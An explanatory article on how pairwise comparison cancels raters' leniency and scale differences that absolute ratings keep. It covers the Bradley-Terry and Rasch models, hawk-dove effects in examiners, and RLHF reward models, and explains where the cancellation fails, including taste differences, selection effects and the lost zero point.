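# Pairwise comparison versus absolute rating: what comparing removes from a person's scale, and what it leaves

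## Why a score reflects the person who gives it

Absolute rating and pairwise comparison both turn people's judgements of quality into numbers. In an absolute rating, a person gives one item a score or label on a fixed scale, such as 8 out of 10, "pass" or a thumbs up. In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two items, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. People have applied both methods to essays, food, image quality and the responses of language models. The main argument for comparing is that people use scales differently, with one giving mostly 8s to the same work that another gives mostly 5s, and that this difference should not affect a choice between two items.

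Suppose a generous rater scores essays A, B and C as 9, 8 and 7, and a harsh rater scores them as 5, 4 and 3. Both rank A first, B second and C third. If both raters score all three essays, the averages are 7, 6 and 5, which preserve that order. But in a large marking job, nobody reads every essay. If only the harsh rater reads A, only the generous rater reads C, and both read B, then A gets 5, B averages 6 and C gets 7. The ranking is reversed, even though neither rater has made a mistake about which essay is better.

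If each rater gets the same items as before but chooses between them instead of scoring them, the harsh rater picks A over B and the generous rater picks B over C. Together, these choices give the order A, B, C, which is correct.

### Leniency, scale spread and taste

Harshness is only one of the ways in which people's scores differ. Two more raters make the others visible:

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C |
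|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Rater 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

*Leniency* is a person's constant tendency to score everything higher (or, if harsh, lower) than others do. Rater 1 differs from Rater 2 only in scoring every essay four points higher. *Scale spread* is how far apart a person's scores are for the same differences in quality. Rater 3 uses eight points to cover a range that Rater 2 covers in two. A *taste difference* is a disagreement about which items are better, rather than how high to score them. Rater 4 has the same average and spread as Rater 1 but thinks C is the best essay.

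Pairwise comparison is meant to remove differences in leniency and scale spread between raters. Raters 1, 2 and 3 would all pick A over B and B over C, so their choices look identical. Rater 4 would pick C over both A and B, and asking for comparisons instead of scores doesn't change that preference.

Real scores mix all of this together, which makes leniency hard to measure. Medical examiners have long called differences in leniency the hawk-dove effect, where hawks are the harsh examiners. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) describes a 1974 analysis of the British exam for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians. One "Examiner X" had seen 367 candidates alongside ten partners, and 46.3% of them passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates. The gap suggests that X was harsh, unless X happened to get weaker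 candidates.

The exam's later format allows a cleaner test because two examiners watch the same encounter between a candidate and a patient and mark it without conferring. A consistent gap between their marks therefore has to come from the examiners. Using data on 1,259 examiners and 10,145 candidates, McManus and colleagues attributed about 87% of the main-effect variance in marks to candidates, 1% to the exam's stations and 12% to examiners' leniency. Adjusting for leniency would have left the result unchanged for 95.9% of candidates. Another 2.6% would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing.

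Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency (‘hawk-dove effect’)*, found a similar result for a European anaesthesiology diploma. They estimated leniency for 325 examiners and found a standard deviation of 0.42, against 1.13 for the candidates' ability. They say candidates account for about three times more variance, but three is roughly the ratio of the standard deviations. Squaring them gives a variance ratio of about seven to one, so examiners account for around 12% of the two combined, much as in the British exam.

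The figure can be much higher than 12%. According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, Harasym and colleagues found in 2008 that examiners' leniency explained 44% of the variability in scores on a test of communication skills, while students' ability explained 10.3%.

### Two ways of asking

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), who work on image quality, doubt that training raters is enough to give them a shared scale. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, they write that even after careful instruction, scales can vary substantially between people, and within one person from one day to another. Their example is LIVE, a popular dataset of image-quality ratings. Its makers collected the scores in seven sessions, each devoted to one kind of distortion such as blur or noise, and each session produced a different scale. To align the scales,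 they had to run eight more experiments in which people re-scored a subset of the images.

Comparing avoids this calibration work, because the person never has to decide what a 6 means. But a single choice holds less information than a score, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly (100 essays make 4,950 pairs). The analysis is also harder, since somebody has to convert the wins and losses into a scale.

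People often confuse two claims about why comparing is better. The first is that comparing is easier or more accurate. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* (2023), a policy note from an English exam board, gives the example that most people guess a stranger's height badly but can almost always tell which of two people is taller. AQA is cautious about extending this to essays. It notes that sceptics of the method say the evidence for a general human advantage at comparing comes mostly from two psychologists, and the quality of writing, unlike height, can't be measured to check the answers. The second claim, which is the one at issue here, is that comparing removes each person's private scale. This could be true even if people were no better at comparing than at scoring.

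### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to convert choices into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their two quality values. In its original form, each item has a positive number, its worth. If essay A has worth a and essay B has worth b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

An essay of worth 3 beats an essay of worth 1 in three comparisons out of four, or 75% of the time. Take logarithms of the worths, call them s and t, and the same formula becomes

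P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)))

Here s − t is about 1.10, and the answer is still 75%. Adding 5 to both s and t doesn't change the difference, so the prediction stays the same. The quality values therefore have no natural zero, and they measure how far apart two essays are without showing how good either one is.

The odds also multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Judges can therefore skip most of the 4,950 pairs. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, point out that with such a model the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of items, whereas comparing every pair would make it grow with the square of that number. Fitting the model means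 finding the quality values that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

The formula has a term for each item but none for the judge. This is useful for dealing with leniency, as the algebra in the next section shows, but it is a weakness when judges' tastes differ. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, returns to an example that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Two tasters judged roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. The first taster chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled totals are 8, 12 and 10, and a statistical test on the pooled data finds almost no difference between the diets. Yet the first taster almost never chose the diet that the second liked best. Bradley attributes the large effects in the data to this disagreement, which the pooled totals hide.

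### From handwriting to language models

According to Pollitt's *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), the marking of students' work began little more than two centuries ago, when universities needed a way to handle growing numbers of graduates. Before that, teachers judged students without giving marks.

The theory of comparison came out of psychophysics, the study of how perceived weight or brightness relates to the physical quantity. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone extended it to qualities that have no physical measure, such as excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he assumed that each look at a specimen produces an impression, which varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. When someone compares two specimens, the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment wins. The proportion of wins then gives the distance between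 the specimens, relative to the size of the variation. In the simplest version of the law, a specimen that wins 84% of the time lies about 1.4 standard deviations above its rival, using the standard deviation of the impressions that a single specimen makes.

Thurstone also saw that a judge in a generous mood will find both specimens in a pair a little better than usual. This is a small form of leniency that varies within one person. In an early warning about taste, the same paper says it is reasonable to pool a group's judgements so long as prejudices about particular features have not left the group "split in some curious way".

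A year or two later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula, as a way of rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley became interested in the problem through taste tests, where tired palates make it hard to judge many samples at once. The formula uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's model uses a normal one. The difference is mostly one of mathematical convenience, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two usually give very similar results in practice. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related.

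Education adopted pairwise comparison late. *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, an article on work at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, mentions a use in language testing in 1993, followed by attempts to compare standards between exam boards. Several British boards may examine the same subject, and a given grade should demand the same performance from each. Earlier studies had asked experts to judge in absolute terms whether a script (a candidate's written answers) was above, at or below a grade boundary. From the late 1990s, experts instead chose the better of two scripts from different boards. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, lists as the method's first advantage that the judges' individual severities are "experimentally removed", because it makes no difference how good a judge thinks the scripts are in absolute terms. In 2004 Alastair Pollitt proposed replacing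 marking altogether with comparative judgement (CJ), which scores work by fitting a statistical model to many pairwise comparisons made by judges. In 2023 the exam board AQA was still unwilling to use CJ for live exams, partly because of the cost.

The most visible use today is in training language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between responses to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, a second model that can score any response. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers use a reward model because people cannot read every response the language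 model produces during training.

A standard reward model is a language model altered to output a single number. Training raises the score of the response that people chose relative to the score of the one they rejected. As in Bradley and Terry's model, the logistic formula above gives the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another, with the reward model's two scores in place of s and t. One early system, TAMER, had people score an agent's actions directly. The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, which Lambert treats as the main starting point of RLHF, had people choose between short clips of an agent playing Atari games. OpenAI later named RLHF as part of the training of ChatGPT. Lambert describes training on relative judgements as the common practice now, with ratings often kept as supplementary data. Even when people can record how strongly they prefer a response,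 developers have often reduced the answer to a win or loss before training.

These judgements come from raters and users. A *rater* is appointed or paid to judge, like an examiner or a data worker. A *user* gives feedback while using a product, and may give an absolute rating by clicking a thumbs up under a single response. In both groups, different people see different responses, so a developer who trains on raw scores has the same problem as in the example of the three essays, but with far more people judging and far less overlap in what they judge.

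### What the evidence has to settle

Leniency cancels in the three-essay example because of the assumption that each rater is equally generous to every essay. People may in fact be generous to some kinds of work and harsh to others. So it is an open question whether leniency cancels when real examiners, tasters and users make the choices, and how much better the resulting scale is.

It is also unclear whether we need to ask for comparisons to get this benefit. The harsh rater gave A a 5 and B a 4, and the generous rater gave B an 8 and C a 7. Subtracting each rater's scores from one another gives the correct order, A, B, C, from ordinary ratings. The benefit may come from each person having judged at least two items, in which case a statistician could correct the ratings afterwards and asking for comparisons would add little. This correction wouldn't work for a user who gives one thumbs up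 and never rates anything else, because there is no second rating to compare it with.

Comparing doesn't remove every error, and it can introduce new ones. Raters still differ in taste. They may also favour the item on the left, judge the second response in light of the first, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A rater who sees one essay at a time can't favour the one on the left, so switching to comparison could remove one bias and add another.

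## The algebra of cancellation and its conditions

Suppose that the impression an essay makes on a reader is the sum of the essay's quality, the reader's leniency and some noise. Noise here means whatever would make the same person judge the same essay a little differently on another occasion. Let s and t be the qualities of essays A and B, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let m be the person's leniency, and let u and v be the noise in the two impressions. Then

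impression of A = s + m + u

impression of B = t + m + v

The person picks A if the first impression is the stronger one, so the choice depends only on whether this difference is above zero:

(s + m + u) − (t + m + v) = (s − t) + (u − v)

The leniency m cancels out. For example, suppose A has quality 1 and noise 0.3, and B has quality 0 and noise 0.6. A lenient person with m = 2 gets impressions of 3.3 for A and 2.6 for B. A harsh person with m = −2 gets −0.7 and −1.4. The difference is 0.7 in both cases, so both people pick A.

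Thurstone knew about generous moods, but he counted them as noise instead of giving them a term in his equations. A shared mood should make the noise in the two impressions correlated, yet his analyses assumed it was uncorrelated. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, gave each person a separate leniency term, as above, and showed that it subtracts out. This perhaps explains why Thurstone's assumption had worked so well. In Andrich's word, the design removes leniency "experimentally", because the person does the subtraction when choosing. The analyst doesn't need to know anyone's leniency, or even how leniency varies across the panel.

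### From noise to the Bradley-Terry formula

How often A wins depends on the distribution of the noise as well as on the difference left by the subtraction. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's model. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random values, gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues trace one rationale for the formula to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. If a sensation comes from many small stimuli, the noise is close to normal when the person responds to their average and typically Gumbel when the person responds to the strongest.

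The difference between two independent Gumbel values with the same spread follows the logistic curve. The chance that A beats B is then σ(s − t), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. According to Andrich, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than 0.01 once rescaled to match. The cancellation of m does not depend on the shape of the noise.

The noise can also come from differences between people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, examine the assumptions needed to apply the formula to preference labels for language models. In their derivation, each annotator is consistent but has a bias for or against each response. These biases affect the choice only through their difference. If an annotator's bias is the same for both responses, it is pure leniency, and the annotator always picks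 the better response. The randomness in the formula therefore comes entirely from biases that differ between responses.

If A beats B 73% of the time, each person might pick A 73% of the time, or 73% of people might always pick A and the rest always pick B. If the dataset has only one choice per person, we can't tell which is true.

### Any increasing scale

Leniency is the simplest way for two people's scales to differ, but the argument covers many others. Suppose a person turns impressions into scores by their own rule, and we know only that a stronger impression always gets a higher score. Then A scores higher than B exactly when A made the stronger impression. The rule can shift, stretch or bend the scale without changing the order.

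*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) treats each reviewer's scale as an unknown increasing function that could have any shape. In one example, a lenient reviewer gives only scores between 0.6 and 1, and a stringent one only scores between 0 and 0.4.

Subtracting one score from another removes a constant added to both, but it doesn't undo a rule that stretches some gaps more than others. Suppose a person squares every impression to get a score. Impressions of 3 and 2 become 9 and 4, while impressions of 2 and 1 become 4 and 1, so two equal gaps in the impressions become gaps of 5 and 3 in the scores. The order of the impressions stays the same, as it would under any increasing rule.

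Real rating scales also have few steps. If the only options are thumbs up and thumbs down, a user who likes both responses but prefers one has to give both a thumbs up. The coarse scale never puts the worse response ahead, but it produces a tie that no later calculation on those two ratings can break. Asking the user to choose between the two responses recovers the order.

One person's ranking doesn't show how far apart the items are. If A always beats B, the gap could be any size above a certain minimum. Statisticians estimate distances from inconsistency in the judgements, either within one person or between people. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set their unit so that an image one unit better than another wins 75% of the time. In their example, an image that wins 23 of 30 comparisons comes out about 1.08 units ahead. An image that wins all 30 comes out infinitely far ahead, which is certainly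 wrong, so they assume that very large distances are unlikely.

### The same cancellation in ratings

Ratings can give the same result if the same person has rated both items. Consider the crudest absolute rating, in which a person either approves of an item or doesn't. Suppose the chance of approval depends on quality plus leniency:

P(approve A) = σ(s + m)

This is a form of the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for tests. In his version, the chance that a pupil passes a test depends on the pupil's ability minus the test's difficulty. Here the essay replaces the pupil, and the judge's harshness replaces the test's difficulty.

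If the person approves of both essays, or of neither, the answers don't show which essay is better. So look only at the cases in which the person approves of exactly one. Assume that the two answers are independent once we fix the person's leniency. Then multiply the chance of approving one essay by the chance of rejecting the other:

P(only A) = e^(s + m) / [(1 + e^(s + m))(1 + e^(t + m))]

P(only B) = e^(t + m) / [(1 + e^(s + m))(1 + e^(t + m))]

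The denominators are the same. Given that the person approved of exactly one essay, the chance that it was A is therefore

e^(s + m) / (e^(s + m) + e^(t + m)) = e^s / (e^s + e^t) = σ(s − t)

That is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with no m in it. Returning to the lenient and harsh people from before, with qualities of 1 and 0, the lenient person approves of A about 95% of the time and of B about 88%. The harsh person approves of A about 27% of the time and of B about 12%. Their pairs of answers divide as follows:

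| | Lenient person (m = 2) | Harsh person (m = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of both | 83.9% | 3.2% |
| Approves of A only | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Approves of B only | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| Approves of neither | 0.6% | 64.4% |
| Share for A when exactly one gets approval | 73% | 73% |

The approval rates look nothing alike, but the last row is identical. A direct comparison would also have produced 73% for both people.

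Andrich distinguishes comparisons, which eliminate the person "experimentally", from this calculation, which does so "statistically". Chamberlain (1979), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, proposed the same remedy for data on siblings or on the same people over time. Statisticians call it conditional likelihood because they fit the model to the answers conditional on how many approvals each person gave.

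Estimating everyone's leniency along with the qualities gives biased results when each person provides few ratings. In a later handbook chapter, Chamberlain cites a proof by Andersen that with two answers per person, the estimated gap converges to twice the true gap as the number of people grows. If someone approves of A but not B, the fitting procedure estimates that their standard lies exactly halfway between the two. It therefore matches the observed 73% to half of the gap. Since σ(1) is 0.73, half the gap comes out as 1 and the whole gap as 2, which would mean that A beats B 88% of the time. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias, because each one adds another unknown leniency.

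### Why ratings are a weaker substitute

The calculation discards most of the answers, while a direct comparison of the two essays always gives one. The lenient person gives a usable pair only about 16% of the time, and the harsh person about 32%. Even someone whose standard lies exactly between the two essays gives one only 53% of the time. A very generous person, with a leniency of 5, gives one less than 1% of the time. Users who click thumbs up on nearly everything would therefore add very little, even with a long history of ratings.

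The calculation also depends on the logistic curve, as Chamberlain points out. Suppose instead that the noise in each impression is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that people approve whenever the impression is above zero. Among the pairs with exactly one approval, the lenient person's approval goes to A about 95% of the time and the harsh person's about 89%, so the result still depends partly on leniency. If the same two people choose directly between the essays, both pick A 76% of the time, because in a direct comparison leniency cancels whatever the shape of the noise.

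When each person gives more than two ratings, there are several ways to form the pairs. A user who has rated six items provides 15 possible pairs, but those pairs reuse the same six answers and so aren't independent. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, randomly split each user's answers into pairs that don't overlap, which gives three pairs here. They drop the pairs with matching answers and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the rest. They can recover some of the information this wastes by repeating the random split many times and averaging the results. They prove that the method's error shrinks about as fast as any method's could, even when each user rates only a few items.

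Andrich reports one early check that comparisons and ratings agree in practice. Wainer, Fairbank and Hough asked people from four communities about events that force changes in a person's life, and found 51 items that fitted the Rasch model and had the same relative values in all four. They then gave five of these items to two groups of students as pairwise comparisons. After an adjustment for the zero point and the unit, the values matched those from the direct responses. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the researchers had already selected items on which the communities agreed, which left little disagreement that could have upset the match.

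### When leniency fails to cancel

Both derivations need m to be the same number for both items, but each person has their own m. If a harsh person judges only A, the better essay, and a lenient person judges only B, A gets approval 27% of the time and B gets it 88% of the time, so the worse essay looks far better. Pairing the two people's answers doesn't help. When exactly one of them approves, the approval goes to A only about 5% of the time, because the formula now contains the gap in quality minus the gap in leniency, 1 − 4 = −3. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make the result more precise but would not remove the error.

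Because of this same-person condition, a user who rates only one response contributes nothing to Yang and Ma's estimate. Such ratings can still be useful if responses are assigned to people at random. If lenient and harsh people are equally common, for example, essay A's approval rate is about 61% and essay B's is 50%, which ranks them correctly. But this relies on leniency averaging out across people, and it fails if, say, harsh users tend to ask for different things from lenient ones.

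Leniency must also stay the same between the two judgements. It probably does when someone compares two responses side by side, but it may not when a user rates one on Monday and the other on Friday. If the user is more generous by 1 when rating B, the quality gap of 1 disappears and A's share of the single approvals falls from 73% to 50%. Chamberlain considers it a weakness of the method that the same formula has to apply on each occasion and that one answer must not affect the next. Side-by-side comparison has a related weakness, since a constant bonus for whichever item comes first would not cancel either.

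Comparisons can also mislead when impressions determine which pairs enter the data. Suppose a chat product shows a second response only when the user asks for one, then records which of the two the user prefers. Suppose also that the two responses are equally good on average, that all users are equally lenient, and that they ask for a second response whenever the first makes a worse impression than usual. The second response will then win 75% of the comparisons, because the first response's impression always comes from the bottom half of the range and so lies, on average, a quarter of the way up.

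Selection that depends only on the people doesn't bias the result. Harsh people can make ten times as many comparisons as lenient ones. They can even receive all the weak essays, so long as some chain of comparisons links those essays to the others. The cancellation doesn't require the stronger assumption that each user sees each item with the same probability, which Yang and Ma need to prove how accurate their estimates are.

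Andrich stresses that a real dataset may not fit the model. To check, Andrich suggests dividing the people into groups that differ systematically, such as those who approve of a lot and those who approve of little, and estimating the items' values separately in each group. If the model holds, the relative values should agree. Dividing people at random is a much weaker test, because two random halves should agree even if the model is wrong.

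### Decisiveness

Two people with the same order of preference may still differ in how reliably they follow it. *Decisiveness* multiplies the difference in quality:

P(A beats B) = σ(k × (s − t))

With a quality gap of 1, a person with k = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a person with k = 0.5 picks A 62%. Sun and colleagues represent k in their derivation by dividing the gap by the spread of the noise.

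A rater's spread on a ten-point scale is poor evidence of how decisive the rater would be when comparing, because a wide range of scores could come from either scale spread or decisiveness. If one person's impressions are another's multiplied by four, noise included, the two would give very different scores but make the same choices. This difference in scale spread cancels because multiplying both sides of a comparison by four never changes which is larger. If a person instead perceives quality differences as four times larger while the noise stays the same, the person also becomes more reliable, and that doesn't cancel.

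Differences in how decisive judges are can even put items in the wrong order. Suppose essays A, C and B have qualities 2, 1 and 0. An indecisive judge with k = 0.5 compares A with B and picks A 73% of the time. A decisive judge with k = 2 compares C with B and picks C 88% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry model has no term for the judge, so it places A one unit above B and C two units above B, which wrongly ranks C above A.

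This problem resembles the three-essay problem with harsh and generous raters, but is milder. It arises because different judges handled different pairs, and it disappears if the judges share the pairs evenly. An analyst with enough comparisons from each judge can also estimate k for each one. As long as every judge prefers the better essay on average, a direct comparison of A with C would still favour A, so the risk is in ranking items that judges have compared only through a third item.

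### Taste

A taste difference adds a term to the gap that depends on both the person and the item. Suppose half the panel sees A as 3 units better than B, and the other half sees B as 1 unit better than A. The average gap is 1 in A's favour. Members of the first group pick A 95% of the time and members of the second 27%, so the panel as a whole picks A 61% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that 61% gives a gap of 0.45, which is less than half the average gap and matches neither group.

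In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) separate the two kinds of disagreement in a model of how people label online comments as toxic. Each rater gives a weight to every feature of a comment and adds up the results. The rater labels a single comment by checking whether its total is above a personal threshold, but compares two comments by checking which total is larger, so the threshold doesn't affect the comparison.

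Comparing two comments removes the effect of a rater's threshold for toxicity but not the effect of their weights. Suppose comment A scores 2 for profanity and 1 for hostility, and comment B scores 1 and 2. A rater who weights profanity at 0.8 and hostility at 0.6 gets totals of 2.2 for A and 2.0 for B. This rater would label both comments toxic with a threshold of 1 and neither with a threshold of 3, but would find A more toxic in either case. A rater with the two weights swapped gets 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B, and finds B more toxic.

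People may also share a weight that the researcher doesn't want. Narimanzadeh and colleagues note that crowdsourced toxicity labels have tended to be higher for comments containing terms related to race or to LGBTQ people. If raters on average treat such a term as a sign of toxicity, they will choose comments containing it as the more toxic ones too often. Narimanzadeh and colleagues say that neither comparisons nor majority votes on single labels remove this bias, although majority voting tended to make it larger in their simulations. Recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't help, because they err in the same direction.

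Andrich knew of this limit too. An earlier paper by Bock had described people who particularly like one item, which affects every comparison they make with it. Andrich thought this less likely for items in a test and added that researchers could check for it. Such preferences seem much more likely for essays or chatbot responses, since people can reasonably want different things from them.

### What comparing loses

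Subtraction removes the two items' overall level of quality along with the person's leniency. Bradley-Terry values therefore have no natural zero, and comparing the two items with each other, however many times, cannot show that both are bad. If the qualities of A and B fall from 1 and 0 to −4 and −5, A still beats B 73% of the time, but the approval rates of a person with a leniency of zero fall from 73% for A and 50% for B to less than 2% and less than 1%.

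The calculation on ratings has the same limitation, since it discards every pair in which the person rejects both items. Chamberlain makes this point more generally. The conditional method gives a clean estimate of the difference between two items and is designed to avoid specifying how leniency is distributed, but an analyst needs that distribution to work out how often people would approve of either item.

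Ratings alone can't determine the level of the items any more than comparisons can. The chance of approval depends on s + m, so if every item were better by 1 and every person harsher by 1, all the approval rates would stay the same. Ratings determine the level only with an added assumption about the people, for instance that their leniency averages zero. That may be reasonable for a large and varied group of users, and many practical decisions depend on it, but more ratings from the same people can't confirm it.

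How much the loss matters depends on the use. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because a developer uses it to find the best one. The right order is enough to pick the best of ten responses, but not to decide whether that response is good enough to show to anyone.

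Preference data usually compares only responses to the same prompt, which leaves even more of the scale undetermined. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predictions for these comparisons, so they contain no direct evidence on whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and suggest comparing across prompts as well. This would put the prompts on a common scale, but adding the same constant to every score would still leave the predictions unchanged.

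Somebody has to supply a reference to fix the scale's zero point. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend giving the undistorted original, where there is one, a quality of zero, so that every other image's value measures how far it falls short. An exam board could do something similar with a script that examiners have already agreed is just good enough to pass. The comparisons would then show which scripts are better than a bare pass, but the examiners would have set the pass standard by an absolute judgement.

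## Correcting ratings with statistics instead

If one person's ratings of two essays already contain a comparison between them, an analyst can keep the ratings and remove the person's scale afterwards. Conditional likelihood does this for approvals and rejections, but it discards most of the answers. A more common approach is to estimate each rater's scale and adjust the scores for it. This preserves how far apart the scores are, which a choice between two essays doesn't record. But the analyst must make assumptions about the shape of people's scales and about who rated what.

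### Subtracting each rater's mean

The simplest correction is mean-centring, which subtracts a rater's average score from each of that rater's scores. If a score is quality plus leniency plus noise, leniency is in both the score and the average, so it cancels. In the three-essay example, the harsh rater's 5 for A and 4 for B become 0.5 and −0.5. The generous rater's 8 for B and 7 for C also become 0.5 and −0.5. B's two values average to 0, which correctly places it between A at 0.5 and C at −0.5.

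However, the gaps are half as large as they should be, since each essay is really one point better than the next. A rater's average reflects the quality of the essays as well as the rater's leniency, and centring removes both. The harsh rater had the better pair of essays, so centring removed that pair's advantage.

With more lopsided batches, centring puts essays in the wrong order. Suppose two raters are equally lenient, and one reads essays worth 9, 8 and 7 while the other reads essays worth 5, 4 and 3. Their raw scores are correct. After centring, both sets become 1, 0 and −1, so the essay worth 5 ranks above the essay worth 7. The raw scores also match those in the first section, where a generous and a harsh rater read the same three essays. If the raters have no essays in common, nobody can tell from the scores whether the raters or the essays differed.

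Comparisons wouldn't solve this problem. If each rater only compares essays from their own batch, no chain of comparisons links the two batches. But the analyst would then see that the relative position of the batches is unknown, whereas centring gives a definite but wrong answer.

One remedy is for raters to share some items. If both raters also score a seventh essay and give it 8 and 4, they differ in leniency by about four points. If both give it a 6, the raw scores need no correction. Instead of centring the scores, the analyst then estimates every essay's quality and every rater's leniency together. In the three-essay example, the raters differ by four points on B, and subtracting 4 from the generous rater's scores gives 5, 4 and 3, which keeps the full gaps between essays. With only one shared essay, any noise in its two scores affects the correction directly, so it is better to share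 more.

In 2022, WMT, an annual conference that ranks machine-translation systems, created this kind of overlap by having several annotators score the same translated segments from 0 to 100. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* uses these scores to study how differently annotators use the scale, and finds that small features of the interface can also influence their scores.

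The other remedy is to assign items to raters at random. Each batch then has average quality apart from luck, which matters a lot in small batches. Let L be the variance of leniency between raters and Q the variance of quality between items. Raw scores contain an error with variance L. Centring replaces it with an error with variance of about Q/n, where n is the number of items per rater, so it helps only if n is larger than Q/L. In the British medical exam that McManus and colleagues studied, Q/L was about 7, so centring would make scores less accurate for an examiner who saw only five candidates.

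Conference reviewers often read only a handful of papers. To illustrate the trouble with small samples, Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah, in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." If papers vary much more than reviewers do, a reviewer's average score over a few papers mostly reflects which papers they received.

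### Dividing by each rater's spread

Centring doesn't remove differences in how widely raters spread their scores. In the first section, Rater 2 scored the essays 5, 4 and 3, and Rater 3 scored them 10, 6 and 2. Centring turns these into 1, 0, −1 and 4, 0, −4. Dividing each rater's centred scores by that rater's standard deviation, which is 1 for Rater 2 and 4 for Rater 3, gives 1, 0, −1 for both. This is called standardising, and the resulting numbers are z-scores.

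Standardising assumes that every rater's batch has the same true average and spread. Suppose two raters use the scale in exactly the same way, but one reads essays worth 8, 5 and 2 and the other reads essays worth 6, 5 and 4. Both sets of ratings become 1, 0 and −1, so the essay worth 6 ties with the essay worth 8.

Estimating a rater's spread also takes more ratings than estimating their average. If each rater gives only two scores and they differ, standardising always turns the higher into 0.71 and the lower into −0.71, whether the original scores were 9 and 2 or 6 and 5. The result shows only which essay the rater scored higher, which is the same information a comparison would have given.

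A single very bad item lowers a rater's mean and widens the spread, which changes the standardised scores of all the rater's other items. Knowles's *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* found, in simulations based on real WMT data, that including an unusually good or bad translation system could also change the system rankings. Knowles notes that WMT's rating procedures had drifted away from some of their original statistical assumptions.

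### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting and dividing treat scores as measurements on a ruler, although the step from 6 to 7 may take a larger improvement than the step from 3 to 4. The many-facet Rasch model instead predicts the chance of each score. It extends the Rasch model from the previous section to scales with several steps and to raters who score the same work on several criteria. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k,

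log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = s − d − h − τ(k)

Here s is the quality of the work, d is the difficulty of the criterion (the Rasch literature calls each criterion an "item"), and h is the rater's severity, which is leniency with the sign reversed. The threshold τ(k) measures how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose an essay has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0 and the threshold between "fair" and "good" is 0.5. A rater who gives one of these two scores will choose "good" 62% of the time if their severity is 0, but only 38% of the time if it is 1. When the same rater scores two essays on the same criterion, the difficulty, severity and threshold are the same for both, so the log-odds of "good" over "fair" differ only by the difference in quality, as in a pairwise comparison.

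*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses this version, in which all raters share the same thresholds. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives each rater separate thresholds. Separate thresholds make it possible to model raters who avoid the ends of the scale, because their middle scores cover a wide range of quality.

The correction can work even when raters disagree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) explains that a harsh rater and a lenient one should give the same comment different scores, and that each needs only to interpret the criteria consistently. Raters who agree closely may still be inaccurate, since they may share a bias that no severity term would remove.

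The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, that each rater is equally severe with everyone, that all criteria separate strong work from weak equally well, and that the order of the work doesn't matter. These are strong assumptions, and Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) relax them in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their version lets a rater's consistency vary and lets each score depend on the quality of the previous person rated, since raters may implicitly compare the two. But each addition is another quantity to estimate, and panels are often small. For a panel of about five raters, Mignemi and colleagues advise against trying to estimate how raters in general vary.

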